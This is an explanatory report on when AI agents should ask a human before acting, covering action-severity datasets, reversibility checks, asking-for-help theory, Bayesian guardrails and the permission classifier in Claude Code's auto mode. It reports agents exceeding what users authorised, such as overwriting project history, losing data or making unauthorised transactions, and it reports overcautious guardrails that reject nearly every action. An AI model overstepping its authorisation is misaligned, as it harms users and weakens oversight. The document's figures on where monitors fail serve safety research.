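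The standard classifier was a weak baseline because its training did not reward abstaining. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 80 per cent, and a developer could make an ordinary classifier abstain unless its confidence exceeds that threshold. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available.

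The effect depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If that penalty were only 0.1, an uninformed guess would have an expected reward of 0.01, and a network that reverts would guess instead of abstaining. Reversion also has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs and impulse noise. In those cases, a reward-predicting network could answer confidently when it should abstain.

### Unfamiliar inputs and severe consequences

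Most unusual inputs are harmless, and a request that looks familiar can have an unprecedented effect. For example, a command to delete a storage block looks much the same whether the block holds test files or a company's only database.

Suppose that 10,000 of a million requests are strange, and that 10 of those would cause severe harm, as would 20 of the 990,000 ordinary-looking requests. A perfect detector of strange requests would flag all 10,000 but catch only 10 of the 30 that would cause severe harm. Finding the other 20 requires predicting what each action will do.

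*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for training and testing such predictions before an agent acts. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions have significant or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or posting a public review. OpenAI's o3 recognised 26 to 51 per cent of the high-risk actions, depending on the test set and whether it received a screenshot or text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised 38 to 59 per cent. Both models are now old.

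Training on the dataset helped more than general ability did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, recognised 14 to 22 per cent of high-risk actions before this training. Afterwards it recognised 90 per cent on new websites of the kinds covered in training, but only 67 per cent on social media and entertainment sites, which the training data had left out. A model that predicts severity is itself a learned model, so it can also become less reliable outside its training range.

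Models also overestimated some risks. They rated clicking a "Checkout" button as high-risk although it did not place an order, and they gave the same rating to individual steps in filling out a passport application that the agent had not yet submitted. A scale with three risk levels also cannot represent unprecedented harm, because an embarrassing review and a ruinous transaction both count as high-risk.

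### Predicting whether an action can be undone

Reversibility is sometimes easier to check than severity, because a developer can look for a specific way to undo the action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes a system that does this before an agent changes anything. Experts first record how each tool's effects can be reversed. The system then searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a partial remedy such as a refund with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The action as a whole gets the lowest step score, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if experts are 95 per cent sure of a remedy that loses a fifth of the value, it scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the system blocks the action.

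On simulated customer-service tasks, the system raised the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Four weaker agents improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, while the two strongest did worse. *POLAR* gives no error rate for the irreversibility judgments and notes that task reward does not measure how much harm was prevented. An agent that often acts wrongly might also benefit from any system that blocks many of its actions.

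Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rate irreversibility separately from severity and from the agent's confidence, because an action may do serious harm even if someone can later compensate for it. They sorted 536 tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read data to R4 for tools whose effects no backup can undo, such as sending information to outsiders. An unlisted tool automatically gets R4 as a precaution.

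There are no reliable error rates here either, because nobody has established the correct labels. Some tools come with hints from their developers about whether they are destructive. Classes derived from these hints differed from Waghmare and Sufi's for 118 of 481 tools, and were lower for 33 of those 118. Sufi also reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the resulting ratings, 75 matched the original list and 67 were higher. Many of the differences were about assumptions, such as who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might see the change first.

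The researchers replayed recorded agent runs and could trace 29 attacks to a specific harmful action. Their rules would have stopped that action in all 29. A simple rule that asks for approval before any change would have stopped 18. Stopping the other 11 required treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. On harmless runs, both approaches would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run.

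Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether supposedly reversible actions could be undone. The documented way to undo a Git commit (a saved version of a set of files) did not fully restore the earlier state if a merge was in progress. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its original contents but erased changes a colleague had made after the agent's edit. An action can therefore be reversible when the agent takes it but stop being reversible once someone builds on the result.

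## Asking a human when the possible harm has no known limit

A system that can pause and consult a person needs a rule for when to do so. The usual rule compares two costs. If an action has a probability p of causing a loss L, and asking costs c in time and attention, the system should ask when

p · L > c

This assumes that the person always stops a harmful action.

### Why the usual rule fails

Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000,000, and asking a human first causes a loss of 1. The action's expected loss is 1,000, so the system should ask. But if the largest loss in the training data was 10,000 and the system's loss model cannot predict anything larger, the model puts the expected loss at 0.01 at most, and the system doesn't ask. It makes this mistake even if its probability estimate is exactly right. With predicted losses capped at 10,000, the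 system asks only when the chance of a loss is above 1 in 10,000, whereas the real loss justifies asking at any chance above 1 in a billion.

Removing the cap can cause the opposite failure, where the system always asks. If the fitted tail has an infinite mean, every action with any chance of a loss from that tail has an infinite expected loss, so the rule treats renaming a file the same as deleting a database.

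Developers can replace the unknown loss with a worst-case limit, such as the value of everything the system can reach. They can also set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and have the system ask a human whenever the probability exceeds it. Or they can list categories of action that always need approval. These rules lead to different decisions in the example.

| Rule | Does the system ask? | What the rule relies on |
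|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, capped at 10,000 | No | No loss exceeding the cap |
| Worst-case loss of 1 billion | Yes | Estimates of probabilities near 1 in a billion |
| Catastrophe tolerance of 1 in 100,000 | No | A definition of catastrophe and a good estimate of its probability |
| Approval for every deletion | Only if the action is a deletion | A complete list of dangerous categories |

No ordinary log can show that a probability is below 1 in a billion, so a system with a very high worst-case limit will ask about almost everything. The limit becomes more useful if developers lower the real worst case. An agent that can spend at most 500 needs to ask only when the chance of losing that amount is above 1 in 500. Categories of actions need no estimate of probability or size, so a badly fitted tail cannot affect them, but they don't protect against harmful actions that nobody listed.

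### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid the size of the loss by treating every catastrophe as equally final. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through T steps is therefore a product:

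μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

A risk of 0.01 per cent per step leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires cutting the risk to about 1 in a million per step, so a tolerance that looks strict for one action can be far too loose for a long run.

Standard learning theory usually requires only that the average error per step shrinks to zero, which still allows a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers. The model assumes these answers carry over to similar inputs, so that using the mentor's action from another input lowers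 the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, no algorithm can meet both requirements in general. The proof divides the inputs into many narrow sections, each with its own safe action, so learning the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess causes catastrophe only 1 time in 40,000 on average, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the safe action in every section always avoids catastrophe.

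The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, two measures of how many arbitrary patterns of actions its policies can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in any small region.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those whose actions differ from the mentor's. It uses these weights to choose a policy for each step, and it asks the mentor what to do when the mentor has never chosen that policy's action for a similar input. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. Learning limits the number of mistakes and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk from each one, so the total added risk approaches zero.

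### Irreversible actions and the meaning of "familiar"

In that model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend it to agents that also earn rewards, in environments where an action can make some states permanently unreachable and nobody resets the agent. They compare the rewards the agent earns on its own path with those the mentor earns on the mentor's path. Without this comparison, a car that crashed early would be judged faultless if it then earned as much reward as a wrecked car can.

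A default algorithm first proposes an action. The state counts as "familiar" here if it lies within a set distance of an earlier state where the agent asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. Suppose a mentor has told a car to brake at many wet junctions. If the default algorithm proposes accelerating at the next one, the car asks for help, however similar the junctions are. Repeated visits to a state without asking for help do not make it familiar.

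When n numbers describe each state, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the bound on the added risk of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps are about 32,000 questions and a 3 per cent added risk when n = 1, and about 530,000 questions and a 53 per cent added risk when n = 10. The guarantee is therefore weak for a realistic agent, whose situation may take thousands of numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

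They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. These distances must also reflect danger. If the risk of cancer jumped once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, for example, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm would have to count as far apart. Two almost identical deletion commands would also have to count as far apart if only one destroyed live data. A developer would need to know which differences matter before seeing the outcomes that reveal them.

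### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses rival models of the world instead of distances. Each model predicts observations and rewards, and the agent updates the models' probabilities as data arrive. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, such as 95 per cent. It chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. If that reward is zero, the agent hands the decision to a mentor. It also does so at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than this worst case.

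A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event E, consider a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before E can tell the two models apart, so the gloomy model keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's probability. If β is high enough to include it, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The chance that the agent ever causes E first is at most

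(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the true model's initial probability. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires the models to cover all but one ten-millionth of the probability. With β at 95 per cent, the formula gives 5,000, which is no guarantee at all.

The developers do not have to describe E or even think of it, so the result covers harms that nobody has imagined. It also covers harmless events, so the agent avoids a new cure just as it avoids a new disaster. Even so, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's and that the agent asks for help less and less often. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, the agent learns to choose the one with the higher reward more than half the time.

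The proof assumes that the true world is among the models, that rewards have fixed limits, that actual rewards never reach zero, and that E is simple enough for the models to detect. The calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

### Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to single actions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their guardrail estimates an upper bound on the chance that an action causes harm and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a fixed threshold. They define harm as a yes-or-no event, so the guardrail doesn't need to estimate how large the harm would be.

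| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average prediction, weighted by each theory's probability, is 0.7 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 1 per cent would allow the action. The cautious bound is the highest prediction from any plausible theory. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is 0.05, theory B qualifies but C does not, so the bound is 2 per cent. If α is 0.004, C also qualifies, and the bound rises to 50 per cent.

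If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true chance of harm. If that initial probability is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so the guarantee does not cover the bound of 2 per cent. The result holds even when the data depend on one another and on the agent's own actions. For independent samples, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version, which uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm (C in the table). The simpler bound holds once there are enough samples, but the theorem does not give the number needed.

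Both results require the true theory to be among the candidates. If every candidate leaves out the mechanism that causes the harm, the highest prediction can still be far too low.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simple game with ten actions and a hidden rule for the rewards, in which any reward above a limit caused an explosion. When α was small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the average prediction.

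Even a guardrail given the true rule allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10 per cent, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Limiting overcaution, calculating the probabilities for realistic theories and allowing for errors in learned estimates remain open problems. A developer could send rejected actions to a human, but with a small α the human would have to review nearly every action.

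### Approval steps in deployed agents

Deployed agents rely mainly on categories of action to decide when to ask a human. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an early web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before critical actions and refuses high-risk tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy in the model's instructions, which developers can change for their own applications. In tests of these confirmations, the flagship model, Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other cases. The card does not report separately how often the model failed to ask and how often it asked needlessly.

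Confirmation policies matter less if the model already avoids harmful actions, but progress on this has been uneven. On tasks containing user data that the model should not overwrite, Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the data intact, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate classifier that checks a coding agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit the current project without this check. For most other actions, the classifier applies more than 20 rules, which cover irreversible deletion, disabled logging, changes to shared systems and similar dangers. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. The system asks a human only after three blocks in a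 row or 20 in one session.

The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, and Anthropic counts these blocks as needless. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

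Vague instructions seem to be much harder. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich, who wrote 128 scenarios about jobs such as deleting old branches and varied how precise the instructions were. The system missed 81 per cent of the risky actions and blocked 20 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers made many of the requests ambiguous on purpose, so these error rates don't represent ordinary use.

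### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than usual.

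Adding a routine human check to the classifier would have helped little. The classifier let through 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of them. The two checks together would have caught 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

Reviewer fatigue affects when a system should ask. If the reviewer stops a harmful action with probability h, asking prevents an expected loss of h · p · L. In the opening example, that is 170 when h is 17 per cent and 50 when h is 5 per cent. Both exceed the 1 lost by asking, but each needless request may tire the reviewer and lower h for the next one. A system that asks about everything could therefore prevent less harm than one that asks rarely.

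People may pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic has made automatic checking by a classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers, but still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to take one has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

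### Cases that are new to the reviewer too

In the theorems about asking for help, the mentor chooses the action. In most deployed systems, a person judges an action that the agent has chosen, which can be harder. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a disastrous sequence of actions that is too complicated for the mentor to have caused by accident. An administrator with a perfect safety record could therefore still approve a disastrous command.

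One remedy is to show the reviewer what the action does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in an isolated environment and reports the effects. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code. In another, a database update also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic mode allowed both commands, which matched the user's requests exactly, but the reports contained enough evidence to block them. The typical report was about 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record of the run. These tests used an automated approver, so they don't show how much the reports would help a tired person. A trial run also reveals less about a payment or a public message, because much of the harm happens outside the test environment.

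Human experience also covers a limited range of outcomes. Plaut and colleagues guarantee the agent's performance only relative to its mentor's. If the mentor's choices carry a 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe per step, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly still has a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over 10,000 steps. They argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the system.

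If a reviewer cannot recognise the harm, h is close to zero and asking prevents almost no loss, however large L is. The system then needs safeguards that do not depend on the reviewer's judgment, such as a tested backup, a delay before the action takes effect or a limit on what the agent can reach. It should also treat an unsure answer as a refusal.
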